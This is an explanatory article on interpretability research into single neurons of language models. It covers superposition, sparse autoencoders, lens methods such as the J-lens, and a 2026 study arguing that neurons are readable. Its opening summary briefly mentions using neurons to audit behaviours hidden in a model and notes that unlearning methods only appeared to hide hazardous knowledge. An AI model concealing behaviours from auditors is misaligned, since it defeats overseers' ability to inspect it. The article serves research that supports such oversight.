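# Reading individual neurons in language models: the Anthropic Fellows' case of November 2026

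## Why researchers stopped studying single neurons

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behavior from its internal computations. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, contains hundreds of thousands or more small units called neurons. Few researchers now study these neurons one at a time, though that is the obvious way to begin. On 23 November 2026, Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap argued in two companion posts on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog that single neurons are easier to interpret than the field had assumed. Dunlap is at Anthropic, and Shone did the work in the Anthropic Fellows Program, through which the company supports AI safety researchers.

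*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reexamines three objections to studying neurons. Earlier work mostly examined what makes a neuron fire. Shone and Dunlap also examine what the neuron then contributes to the model's output, using the J-lens, a method that translates a vector inside the model into the words it makes more likely. They report that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, and that the many neurons behind a fact generally represent concepts related to it. In *Part 2*, they apply neurons to practical tasks. At spotting harmful text, the neurons they selected mostly beat searches by keyword or by similarity, but classifiers that had learned from labeled examples usually did better still. Neurons also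 steered a model's behavior about as well as trained methods did, and helped an auditor find behaviors that someone had hidden in a model. Most of the "unlearning" methods they tested, which are meant to remove hazardous knowledge from a model, appeared only to hide it.

### The parts of a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. Software picks one, adds it to the sequence, and runs the model again. Nearly all current models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers, often a few dozen. At each token position, the model maintains a vector, a list of thousands of numbers, which researchers call the residual stream. This vector starts out as a code for the token itself. Each layer adds its output to the vector, and the final version determines the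 prediction.

Inside each block, a component called attention moves information between token positions. The MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron") then processes each position separately, and the neurons sit here: a neuron, in this literature, is one hidden unit of an MLP layer. Its input weights compute how well the residual stream matches a certain pattern, and the result is a single number, the neuron's activation on that token. When the activation is large, researchers say that the neuron fires. Each neuron also has an output vector, which stays the same whatever the text. The neuron adds this vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. With activations *a*₁, *a*₂, … and output vectors *w*₁, *w*₂, …, the neurons of one layer together add

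*a*₁*w*₁ + *a*₂*w*₂ + *a*₃*w*₃ + …

Shone and Dunlap use Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model from Meta. It has 32 such layers with 14,336 neurons each, or about 459,000 neurons in all.

Researchers often use four tools to study these parts. Ablation means switching a component off, for instance by setting its activation to zero, to see what the model does without it. Finetuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a much smaller set of texts, to change how it behaves. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations, with labeled examples, to distinguish, for example, harmful requests from harmless ones. A steering vector is added to the residual stream to push the model toward a behavior, such as refusing more requests. Shone and Dunlap point out that neurons are already part of the model, so using them doesn't require labeled data as probes and steering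 vectors do. This is much of their appeal, provided researchers can tell what the neurons mean.

### Cats, cars and curves

In 2020, research on single neurons looked promising. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) reported on thousands of hours spent studying individual neurons in image classifiers, mainly those of InceptionV1. Some neurons detected curves in a particular orientation, and the evidence for this was unusually thorough. When the researchers optimized an image to make such a neuron fire, the image showed curves. When they rotated a photograph that made it fire, the neuron gradually stopped firing and the one for the next orientation started. They even set the weights of a replacement neuron by hand, based on their understanding of the mechanism, and it behaved much like the original. They also traced the connections between neurons and found what they called circuits, small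 groups of units whose weights implement a recognizable procedure, such as detecting a car from its wheels and windows.

The same essay described a neuron that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues concluded that these did not share some subtle visual property, because the optimized images showed whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts separately. A neuron that fires on several seemingly unrelated inputs is called polysemantic. Such neurons quickly make circuits hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, which nobody can examine one by one.

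They proposed superposition as the likely cause, meaning that a network spreads a concept over many neurons, presumably to fit in more concepts than it has neurons. Nick Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, has since argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and his colleagues misread this early evidence. The suspicion that concepts need not line up with single units is much older than *Zoom In*. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces it to work by Paul Smolensky in 1986.

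### Three concepts in two dimensions

A small example shows how superposition would work. Suppose a layer has two neurons, so its state is a point in a plane, and it has to store three concepts, A, B and C. Each concept gets an arrow of length 1, and the arrows are 120 degrees apart. A is (1, 0), B is (−0.5, 0.87) and C is (−0.5, −0.87). The layer stores a concept by adding its arrow to the state. To read the concept back, we take the dot product of the state with the concept's arrow, which measures how far the state lies in that direction, and replace any negative result with zero.

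| Concepts present | Stored point | Raw readings for A, B, C | Readings with negatives set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The −0.5 readings in the top row are interference. Because the arrows are not at right angles, storing A also changes the readings for B and C. This does no harm here because the cutoff removes negative readings. When A and B are both present, each comes back at half strength, and when all three are present, the arrows cancel and all three concepts are lost. So the scheme works well only if the concepts seldom occur together. If each is present 5% of the time, independently of the others, two or more occur together in about one in twenty of the cases where any is present. That share rises to more than half if each is present half the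 time.

The first neuron's activation is the first coordinate of each concept's arrow: 1 for A, and −0.5 for both B and C. (Activations in many current models can go below zero too.) Someone who records only this neuron sees it react to all three concepts and can't tell B from C. The concepts are arranged in an orderly way, but their arrows don't all lie along the axes.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that ordinary training can produce this arrangement without anyone designing it. They trained very small networks to squeeze a list of numbers *x*, each standing for one concept, into a shorter list *h* and then to restore it:

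*h* = *Wx*, and *x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*).

The columns of *W* are the concepts' directions, *b* is an adjustable offset, and ReLU is the cutoff from the example, which sets negative numbers to zero. Training minimized the squared difference between *x* and *x*′, weighted by each concept's importance. The researchers varied how often each concept was absent.

When the network had two dimensions and five concepts that were always present, it stored the two most important concepts at right angles and dropped the other three. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. For three equally important, equally rare concepts, the best arrangement is the equilateral triangle above. The network needs the cutoff to store more concepts than it has dimensions. In a purely linear network, the penalty for interference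 always cancels the gain from an extra concept. With the cutoff, negative interference causes no error as long as only one concept is present.

Real networks can fit far more directions than a plane can. A space of *n* dimensions has only *n* directions at exact right angles to one another, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with *n*. Language is also full of rare concepts. Elhage and colleagues mention that language models have information about people with a modest public presence, whose names presumably make up fewer than one token in a million.

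Neurons compute as well as store information. In a further experiment, Elhage and colleagues gave a network 40 neurons and had it calculate the absolute values of 100 numbers. A clean solution takes two neurons per number, one for the positive side and one for the negative, so the network could handle only 20 numbers this way. When the numbers were nearly always nonzero, each neuron responded to a single number. As nonzero values became rarer, a few neurons began responding to several numbers, and when each number was nonzero only one time in a thousand, all the neurons were highly polysemantic. Between these extremes, many neurons had one main number that produced their strongest activations and others that produced only weak ones. Researchers had already noticed something similar in real language models, where a neuron can seem to respond to one thing when only its strongest activations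 are examined, but to a mixture when weaker ones are included.

The paper described how much of this carries over to a full-sized model as "very unclear." The toy networks, which had made-up data and a made-up task, proved that superposition can happen and gave a reason why it should be common in language models, but this is weaker evidence than finding it there. The post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes the two terms. Polysemanticity is something researchers observe in neurons, and superposition is one explanation for it. Another is that a model could represent two concepts in two dimensions, at right angles and with no crowding, but along directions rotated 45 degrees from the neurons' axes, so that both neurons respond to both concepts.

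Still, superposition became the leading explanation, and recent overviews continue to teach it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, adds that rare concepts are the natural candidates for superposition, while frequent or safety-critical ones may require cleaner directions. The explanation was discouraging for anyone hoping to read neurons. It implied that closer study would not help, because if a layer holds more concepts than neurons, some neurons must represent more than one concept.

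### From neurons to features

In 2023, OpenAI made the first attempt to describe a language model's neurons in bulk. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 passages marked with a neuron's activations, and GPT-4 wrote a short description of the neuron, such as "fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment." A model then used only that description to predict the neuron's activations on other text. Descriptions scored higher the closer these predictions came to the real activations. OpenAI released descriptions for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, an older model, and acknowledged that GPT-4 still gave worse explanations than people did. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* reported that the method did worse on larger models. Cammarata, who started the project, later recalled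 that about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure.

Low scores like these could mean that the neurons have no simple meaning or that the descriptions are bad. A follow-up, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), tested the descriptions more strictly by checking whether a neuron fires on all the text that fits its description and on no other text, and whether intervening on the neuron changes how the model handles the concept. Even GPT-4's most confident descriptions had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect on how the model handled those concepts. These results did not settle which interpretation of the low scores was right. The paper closed by questioning whether natural language is a good medium for explanations and whether neurons are the right level to explain.

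*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) moved the field away from single neurons. It studied about the simplest language model that still has an MLP layer, with one block and 512 neurons. One neuron responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text. Bricken and colleagues had first tried to build networks without such neurons by forcing very few to be active at a time, but it hadn't worked. To explain why, they describe a network with a single neuron and four equally frequent situations, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires in only one situation, the network assigns all its probability to the correct token there and splits its probability evenly among three tokens in the others, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires in two situations, the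 network always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training minimizes loss, so it favors the mixed neuron even where superposition is impossible.

So they left the network as it was and trained a second one to untangle it. This is a sparse autoencoder. It takes the list **x** of the layer's 512 activations and rewrites it as a sum of items from a much larger dictionary:

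**x** ≈ **b** + *f*₁**d**₁ + *f*₂**d**₂ + *f*₃**d**₃ + …

Each **d** is a fixed direction in the space of the 512 neurons, and each *f* measures how strongly that item, which researchers call a feature, is present on the current token. The autoencoder is trained to reproduce **x** accurately while keeping the total size of the *f*s small, so most of them are zero for any given token. The method depends on this sparsity, because with thousands of unknowns and only 512 numbers there are endless ways to write **x** as a sum, and allowing only a few active features narrows them down. The version that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely had 4,096 features and was trained on activations from 8 billion tokens.

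One feature fired on Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13% of the model's training text but 81% of the tokens on which this feature was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. Ablating the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters, which showed that the model used it. No neuron matched it. The most similar neuron responded to a mix of non-English languages, of which Arabic was a small part. One author also rated the interpretability of 162 features and neurons on a scale that ran to 14, without knowing which were features and which were neurons. He looked at weak activations as well as strong ones, because many polysemantic neurons seem to respond to only one thing if you look only at their strongest activations. The median neuron scored 0, which meant that he could not form any hypothesis about it, while the median feature scored 12.

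That is a very large gap, and the blind rating was a sensible precaution. But the comparison used one rater and one tiny model, and Bricken and colleagues acknowledged that they had cherry-picked the features they examined in detail for ease of analysis. The dictionary was also incomplete. When they replaced the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model kept 79% of the benefit that the layer brings to its predictions. These limitations did little to slow the move away from neurons. A separate team had reached similar conclusions at about the same time in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), and Anthropic, announcing its own researchers' result, wrote that the next main obstacle to interpreting large models was "engineering rather than science."

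### The three objections

Shone and Dunlap write that most interpretability tools today rely on learned features, directions in the residual stream (including probes and steering vectors), or separate models that describe activations in words. Researchers have also come to doubt sparse autoencoders, but few have returned to studying neurons as a result. Shone and Dunlap attribute the case against neurons to three observations.

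One reason the Fellows give is that "a single neuron often fires on several unrelated inputs." They cite work from *Zoom In* to *Towards Monosemanticity* and the poor fit of automated neuron descriptions. They also cite a 2021 study by Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues, which found that the explanation of a neuron depends on the collection of text used to find it. On this evidence, a neuron's firing is a poor guide to which concept is present.

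Another objection is that "the way a concept is represented can change between two layers." Shone and Dunlap list four studies between 2023 and 2025, starting with one by Nora Belrose and colleagues, that suggest layers do not share coordinates, even though they all add to the same residual stream. If so, two neurons with nearly the same output vector, one early in the model and one late, might contribute quite different things, and a researcher who had worked out the neurons of one layer would have to start again at the next.

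Finally, they write that "facts seem to be spread across many neurons," citing work by Neel Nanda and colleagues in 2023 and Bilal Chughtai and colleagues in 2024. This problem would remain even if every neuron had a single clear meaning. The fact that Paris is the capital of France would still depend on many neurons in several layers, so someone who wanted to delete or correct it couldn't do so in one place.

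## How to read what a neuron adds to the output

Reading a neuron from its output side, as Shone and Dunlap do, requires some arithmetic inside the neuron and then a way to turn a vector into words.

### A neuron with a gate

A neuron in GPT-2 compares the residual stream with a single pattern of input weights. The neurons of Llama-3.1-8B, like those of most recent language models, compare it with two patterns and multiply the results. Let **x** be the residual stream at the current token, after a rescaling step that keeps its size steady. The neuron's activation is

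*a* = SiLU(**g** · **x**) × (**u** · **x**),

and the neuron adds *a***w** to the residual stream.

The vectors **g**, **u** and **w** are each 4,096 numbers long in this model, and they don't change once training is over. **w** is the output vector. Engineers also call it the neuron's column of the down projection, the matrix that turns a layer's 14,336 activations back into a residual-stream vector. The function SiLU(*z*) = *z*/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ) acts as a gate. It leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and squashes large negative ones almost to zero. The name for the whole design is SwiGLU. With some made-up inputs, it works like this:

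| **g** · **x** | **u** · **x** | Activation *a* | What the neuron adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 7.86 | a large multiple of **w** |
| 4 | −2 | −7.86 | a large multiple of −**w** |
| −4 | 2 | −0.14 | almost nothing |
| −4 | −2 | 0.14 | almost nothing |

When **g** · **x** is positive, the gate is open, and the sign of **u** · **x** determines which way the neuron pushes. −**w** lowers the probability of the words that **w** makes more likely, so a researcher who reads **w** for a neuron that mostly works as in the second row will get a list of the words it suppresses. Strong negative activations also matter. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied a larger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and found that neurons have most of their influence at the two extremes, above the 97th percentile of their activations and below the 3rd.

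Shone and Dunlap call a neuron a "context-gated steering vector." Researchers choose an ordinary steering vector and add it themselves, whereas a neuron's **w** is built into the model, which adds it only when the context produces a suitable match with **g** and **u**. These two sets of input weights determine when the model adds **w**, how strongly, and whether with a positive or negative sign. They don't affect the direction of **w** itself, so working out **w** once is enough to know everything the neuron can add, apart from its sign and size.

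### Turning a vector into words

People can't interpret a list of 4,096 numbers directly, so interpretability researchers translate such lists with tools called lenses. *the logit lens zoo* (mischief, 2026), a survey of these tools, loosely defines a lens as anything that turns a model's activations into somewhat human-interpretable output, usually a probability for each token.

The oldest method in the family is the logit lens, which reuses the model's last step. After the final layer, a language model multiplies the residual stream by a fixed table, the unembedding matrix, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The dot product of a token's row with the residual stream is that token's score. The logit lens does the same with a vector from an earlier layer, as if the layers in between did nothing. This works reasonably well near the end of a model, but the results degrade in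 earlier layers because the layers in between do a lot.

In July, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to correct for those layers. It measures how they respond to a small change in the residual stream at one layer and one token position in a prompt. The change spreads through the remaining layers and shifts the final residual stream at that position and at later ones. If the change is small enough, the shift is proportional to it, and a table of numbers called the Jacobian matrix describes the relationship completely. Each column of the table gives the shift in the final residual stream caused by a change in one coordinate.

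A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to say something with whatever that prompt happens to require. So Gurnee and colleagues averaged the Jacobians over positions and over 1,000 prompts resembling ordinary training text. The result is one matrix per layer:

*J* = average of ∂**h**(final layer, position *t*′) / ∂**h**(this layer, position *t*), over prompts and all *t*′ ≥ *t*,

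where **h** is the residual stream. A public release called *jspace-lenses* contains such matrices for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the version of the model that Meta trained to follow instructions. There are 32 of them, each with 4,096 rows and columns.

To read a neuron's output vector **w**, you first multiply it by *J* to estimate how the final residual stream would move. The last step, unembedding, takes the dot product of the result with each token's row of the unembedding matrix. The tokens with the highest scores are the reading. When the J-lens reads a whole residual stream, it also normalizes *J***h** and converts the scores to probabilities. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) gives the full formula, which shows that, apart from a fixed weight on each coordinate, normalizing divides every token's score by the same number and so doesn't change the ranking.

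Gurnee and colleagues mainly used the lens on the model's full state at some point in a text, but it suits neurons well because a Jacobian describes the response to a vector added to the residual stream, and adding such a vector is all a neuron does. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) also uses the lens on fixed directions, ranking tokens by their scores for a direction and reporting both the top and the bottom of the list. For a neuron, the bottom of the list for **w** is the top of the list for −**w**, so one calculation covers both signs.

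### A worked example

Suppose the residual stream has three coordinates instead of 4,096, the neuron's output vector is **w** = (2, −1, 1), and the model can output only the words "tea" and "rain." We estimate *J* from two texts. Each row of the table gives the change in the final vector when one coordinate goes up by 1.

| Nudge | Response in text A | Response in text B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
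| First coordinate | (0, 2, 1) | (0, 2, −1) | (0, 2, 0) |
| Second coordinate | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Third coordinate | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |

The two texts disagree about one thing. Nudging the first coordinate raises the final vector's third coordinate in text A and lowers it in text B. That effect belongs to the particular texts, and averaging removes it. The estimated effect of **w** is then

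*J***w** = 2 × (0, 2, 0) − 1 × (1, 0, 0) + 1 × (0, 0, 1) = (−1, 4, 1).

If the unembedding row for "tea" is (2, 0, 1) and the row for "rain" is (0, 1, 1), the dot products are −1 for "tea" and 5 for "rain," so the neuron's output vector promotes "rain." The logit lens skips *J* and takes the dot products with **w** directly. This gives 5 for "tea" and 0 for "rain," so it wrongly ranks "tea" above "rain."

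If the neuron's activation is −3 instead, it adds −3**w**. The scores become 3 for "tea" and −15 for "rain," so the same neuron now promotes "tea."

Real models come with no answer key, so Gurnee and colleagues tested the lens by intervening. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answered, "Soccer" appeared strongly in the J-lens reading. They then removed the part of the residual stream along the lens's direction for "Soccer" and added an equal amount along its direction for "Rugby," changing nothing else, and the model answered "Rugby." Across 14 categories, such as countries and animals, such swaps put the new word among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials. So the lens's direction for a word does push a model toward saying it, at least in this sort of task.

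### The "John" neuron

Shone and Dunlap illustrate the procedure with neuron 2,760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The neuron is active on a prompt about a password-cracking tool and on a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it adds "John" to the output. The tool is called John the Ripper, and tradition attributes the fourth Gospel to John. Anyone who sorted neurons by their inputs would probably call this one polysemantic, since the two subjects have little to do with each other.

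Only the neuron's negative activations occur with the gate open, as in the second row of the table of activations above. Its positive activations come from a closed gate and a negative **u** · **x**, as in the bottom row, and are usually weak. In practice, the neuron therefore adds −**w**, so "John" is at the top of the list only if one flips the sign.

The neuron's automated description, from a set that Choi and colleagues produced in 2024, covers what makes it fire and doesn't mention John. John is the answer to both prompts, so the word presumably hasn't appeared yet when the neuron fires. A description can be accurate about the input and still miss the one thing the two inputs have in common. A low score for such a description, or an incoherent-looking list of passages, is therefore weak evidence that the neuron is incoherent.

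The neuron in this example could still have two meanings, an apostle and a piece of software, that happen to share a spelling. The J-lens can't show whether it does, because it scores tokens, and "John" is the same token in both cases. "Adds John" is a complete and useful account for predicting what the model will say next, but this neuron would be a misleading place to look for the model's representation of the apostle.

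The neuron's position also makes it easier to read. It is in layer 28 of 32, close to the output, so the Jacobian has little left to approximate. Activity that late mostly concerns the very next token. Elie, in *J-space, open models*, measured how far a nudge reaches in six open models, using experiments that an AI agent designed in part and ran almost by itself. In the deepest layers, only 3 to 6% of a nudge's immediate effect carried over to the following token. A neuron in the middle of the model is a harder case, because its effect might surface as a theme several sentences later. One well-chosen neuron is also little evidence of how often neurons contribute unrelated concepts, which would take a systematic audit to measure.

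Shone and Dunlap also consider what activates a neuron. In their practical tests, a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons using the passages that activated them most, their automated descriptions and their J-lens readings together. The passages and descriptions help show when a neuron fires, and the J-lens helps show what it does then. Tigges and colleagues put more work into when neurons fire, using research agents to write descriptions that predict it.

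### How readings go wrong

The J-lens ranks the whole vocabulary for any vector, even a random one, so some tokens always come first and the reading always looks like an answer. This makes it important to know where the method tends to fail.

This method fails most clearly in early layers. Gurnee and colleagues found readings in roughly the first third of a model to be noisy and largely uninterpretable. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, reports that the most informative layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 lie between about 38% and 92% of its depth. If the first third of Llama-3.1-8B is equally hard to read, that rules out ten or eleven layers, which contain around 150,000 neurons.

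Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) offer a mathematical reason in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*. A Jacobian is a straight-line approximation to what the later layers compute, reliable only for small changes. They prove that the average of many Jacobians equals the best single linear fit to the later layers if the activations follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions). There are two sources of error, because real activations are only approximately Gaussian and the later layers aren't linear. In Qwen3-8B, both errors shrank as the starting layer got closer to the end. An early neuron has to be read through almost the entire model, including the nonlinearity of all the layers in between.

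The averaging also causes problems. Yan and colleagues measured how strongly each position in a text influences each later one, and found that a small share of the pairs carries most of the influence. A plain average weights every position equally, so the many unimportant ones mostly add noise. When the researchers kept only the 10 to 20% of positions with the strongest influence, the lens recovered the correct intermediate concepts considerably more often. As Elie points out, *J* also depends on which texts it is averaged over. This is a particular problem for neurons, because a neuron may be active in only a few kinds of context, while *J* describes how the model responds across ordinary text, where the neuron is mostly inactive.

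The standard J-lens has one direction per token, so it has no entry for a concept that takes several tokens to write. For "John the Ripper", it could show "John" but not the tool. Other content may not correspond to words at all. Gurnee and colleagues took a model's internal vectors for various concepts and split each into a part that a few J-lens directions could reproduce and a remainder. The first part held a median of only 6 to 7% of the vector's variance, but swapping it brought the new word into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, against 5% for the remainder. The model presumably still uses the remainder for something. The researchers also found that few features of a sparse autoencoder line up with the J-lens directions, and that the ones that don't are mainly about syntax and bookkeeping. A neuron that keeps track of open brackets would still get a list of top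 words, but the list might be meaningless.

Attempts to reproduce the J-lens have had mixed results. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the J-lens did worse than the simpler logit lens in all 11 layers tested. The correct answer typically ranked in the hundreds or thousands and reached single digits only in the last layer. The replication first used 30 text sequences, compared with 1,000 prompts in the original work, but increasing the number to 150 hardly changed the outcome. But *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reproduced the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B and predicts that the lens will be useful but limited, for example for generating hypotheses when a model behaves strangely. GPT-2 is a small, old model, so the two results can both be right. Llama-3.1-8B is between these models in size and age, which is one more reason to treat a reading as a hypothesis.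 Shone and Dunlap treat their readings this way and test them by switching neurons off or by moving the neurons' outputs to other layers.

### The R-lens and the J++ lens

Two variants try to fix the noise. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* introduced the R-lens, which changes how the Jacobians are calculated. Software calculates a Jacobian by working backwards from the output through each layer, and small errors build up on the way. The R-lens replaces some of the exact derivatives on this backward pass with simpler rules. It treats the scale factor in each normalization step and the nonlinear part of SiLU as constants.

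Another R-lens rule applies to the gated neuron. Both factors in SiLU(**g** · **x**) × (**u** · **x**) depend on **x**, so when the gate is well open, making **x** 1% larger makes the product about 2% larger. An ordinary derivative therefore counts the neuron's contribution roughly twice. The R-lens gives each factor half the credit, which corrects the double counting.

The two lenses can differ greatly in early layers. On the word "Jordan" in a sentence about Michael Jordan's sport, the R-lens showed "basketball" at layer 4 and the J-lens only at layer 20. On "Verona," the R-lens ranked "Italy" first at around layer 5, while the J-lens ranked it below 1,000th. The inventors also tested whether models use these directions. They took 30 questions that require an unstated intermediate step, such as naming the capital of the country where sushi originated, and removed the direction for the intermediate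 answer from the residual stream. In nearly all the models they tried, removing the R-lens direction lowered accuracy much more than removing the J-lens direction.

Gurnee and colleagues had left open whether early layers contain little that a model could put into words or whether the lens fails to find it. The R-lens results favor the second explanation, at least for some concepts. However, the smallest models in the comparison showed no improvement and the advantage grew with model size, so it's unclear how much the R-lens would help with an 8-billion-parameter model like Llama.

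The J++ lens, like the neuron work, came out of the Anthropic Fellows Program. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) described it in October in *Circuits Updates* as a way to keep positions with noisy Jacobians from corrupting the average. They sort the activations at each layer into clusters, calculate a Jacobian for each cluster, and combine the Jacobians using learned weights. In practice, the weights mostly discard clusters that give poor readings. The method also includes the R-lens rules and a filter for spurious tokens. In their tests, it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the J-lens or the R-lens, though Anthropic asks readers to treat these updates like preliminary results shared by a colleague at a lab meeting.

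Shone and Dunlap present the readings in both posts as J-lens readings. Repeating them with the newer J++ lens would be fairly easy, because it is still one matrix per layer and can replace *J* in every formula above. The reading of the John neuron would probably stay much the same, because that neuron is late in the model. Readings of neurons in the first third of the model are the most likely to change.

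## Checking whether a neuron mixes unrelated concepts

Plenty of evidence shows that a single neuron can fire on several unrelated inputs. Shone and Dunlap accept this evidence but question what follows from it. The older experiments they cite measured different things, and one of the best known didn't study MLP neurons.

### Phrases that share a neuron

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, searched seven open language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, for neurons dedicated to a single property of the text. They trained sparse probes, which are classifiers limited to one or a few neurons, for more than 100 properties. If a probe can recognize French from one neuron, that neuron may well be dedicated to French.

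Among these were 21 compound words, such as "social security" and "prime factors," whose meanings differ from those of their two words taken separately. The researchers found many neurons that distinguished a compound almost perfectly from other phrases containing one of its words. But when they tested the same neurons on much more text, the neurons fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven." On a sample of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on a fragment of German words beginning with "Schönhe," so anyone who read only those 20 examples would have missed nearly everything else the neuron does.

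The model can still recognize "social security" by combining neurons. In one layer, three neurons each fired on the phrase and on many other things, but the sum of their activations separated it almost perfectly from every other phrase the researchers observed. For example, if each neuron fires with strength 1 on "social security" and on ten other phrases, and the three sets of other phrases don't overlap, the sum is 3 for "social security" and at most 1 for anything else. This works well for phrases because only one phrase of a given length can end at a given token, so responses to several other phrases can't add up to a false detection. Gurnee and colleagues believed this was the first example of superposition among the neurons of a real language model. Statistics of the weights suggested that superposition was much more common in the first quarter of the MLP layers than in the rest.

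Neurons in the middle layers seemed to mix unrelated concepts less. One fired on the word "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages. Others seemed to respond only to French. Switching off one of these in the smallest model raised the model's loss on French text by 8% on average, with almost no effect on other text. In the largest model, the increase was only 0.2%. But Gurnee and colleagues stressed that it is extremely difficult to prove that a neuron has only one meaning, because a random sample of text may not include a rare second trigger.

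### An illusion in BERT

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) reports the other classic result. BERT is an older language model from Google. The researchers fed it sentences from four collections of text and looked at the ten sentences in each collection that most activated a given neuron. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a question-and-answer website were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia passages began with dates, and those from novels described people taking things out of pockets and bags. Any one of these sets would have supported a confident description of the neuron, but the three descriptions would have had nothing in common.

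Pairs of annotators then examined 25 randomly chosen neurons, without knowing whether each set of ten sentences held a neuron's top sentences or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the neurons' sets and in 14% of the random sets. On average, a neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

The study also tested random directions in BERT's activation space, and 82% of these produced a pattern. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to how BERT arranges sentences. Each collection of sentences occupies its own region of the space, and similar sentences lie close together within it. The ten sentences farthest along any direction will therefore often be close together and look alike, whether or not the direction represents a concept.

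This is a good reason to distrust top examples from a single collection. It is much weaker evidence against neurons in Shone and Dunlap's sense. The "neurons" in this study were the 768 coordinates of BERT's final state for a sentence, which corresponds to the residual stream. An MLP layer applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which gives each neuron's axis a special role. The coordinates of the residual stream have no such role, as Gurnee and colleagues explain, so there was little reason to expect any one of them to have its own meaning.

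*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024), an earlier reply to Bolukbasi and colleagues, also looked at outputs. It studied neurons that promote one specific next token, and argued that these are more likely to behave consistently whatever the context. For each neuron, it used strongly activating prompts from at least two collections. It acknowledged that the illusion could return if a neuron's strongest activations occurred in only one kind of text.

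### Mixed inputs and mixed outputs

A neuron that fires on unrelated inputs can be doing one of several things, which a test of its inputs alone would lump together. Here are three made-up neurons that all fire on both chess reports and surfing reports:

| Neuron | What it adds on a chess report | What it adds on a surfing report |
|---|---|---|
| Shared output | "board" | "board" |
| Two signs | "board" | the opposite vector, which promotes "engine" |
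| Mixed output | "board" and "Tuesday" | "board" and "Tuesday" |

The John neuron belongs in the top row. The middle row is possible because a negative activation reverses the output vector. A neuron in that row contributes different things in different contexts, but it has only two readings, and the sign of the activation determines which one applies.

Only the bottom row shows the kind of mixing that superposition predicts. The neuron adds "Tuesday" even when the text has nothing to do with days of the week, and the rest of the model has to cancel or ignore it. Shone and Dunlap found this in at most about 1% of their sampled cases.

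The 1% figure is a share of cases, which isn't necessarily the share of neurons that are mixed. The relationship depends on the sampling, which is the subject of two appendices to the post, a "J-share census" and a "Type 3 audit." Because the output vector is fixed, a neuron with a mixed vector adds the same mixture every time it fires with the same sign. If every neuron is equally likely to be sampled, 1% of cases means roughly 1% of neurons, or about 4,600 in Llama-3.1-8B. If the sample follows the tokens on which neurons fire, neurons that fire often count more, and a larger number of mixed neurons that seldom fire could go almost unnoticed.

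The share of mixed neurons also depends on whether unreadable ones are counted. Suppose 1,000 readings include 400 meaningless lists of tokens, 590 that show one concept and 10 that show two. The mixed share is 1% of all readings, but 1.7% of those that show any concept. Both figures are low, so the choice wouldn't overturn the finding. A larger worry is that a 1% rate doesn't mean the other 99% are easy to understand.

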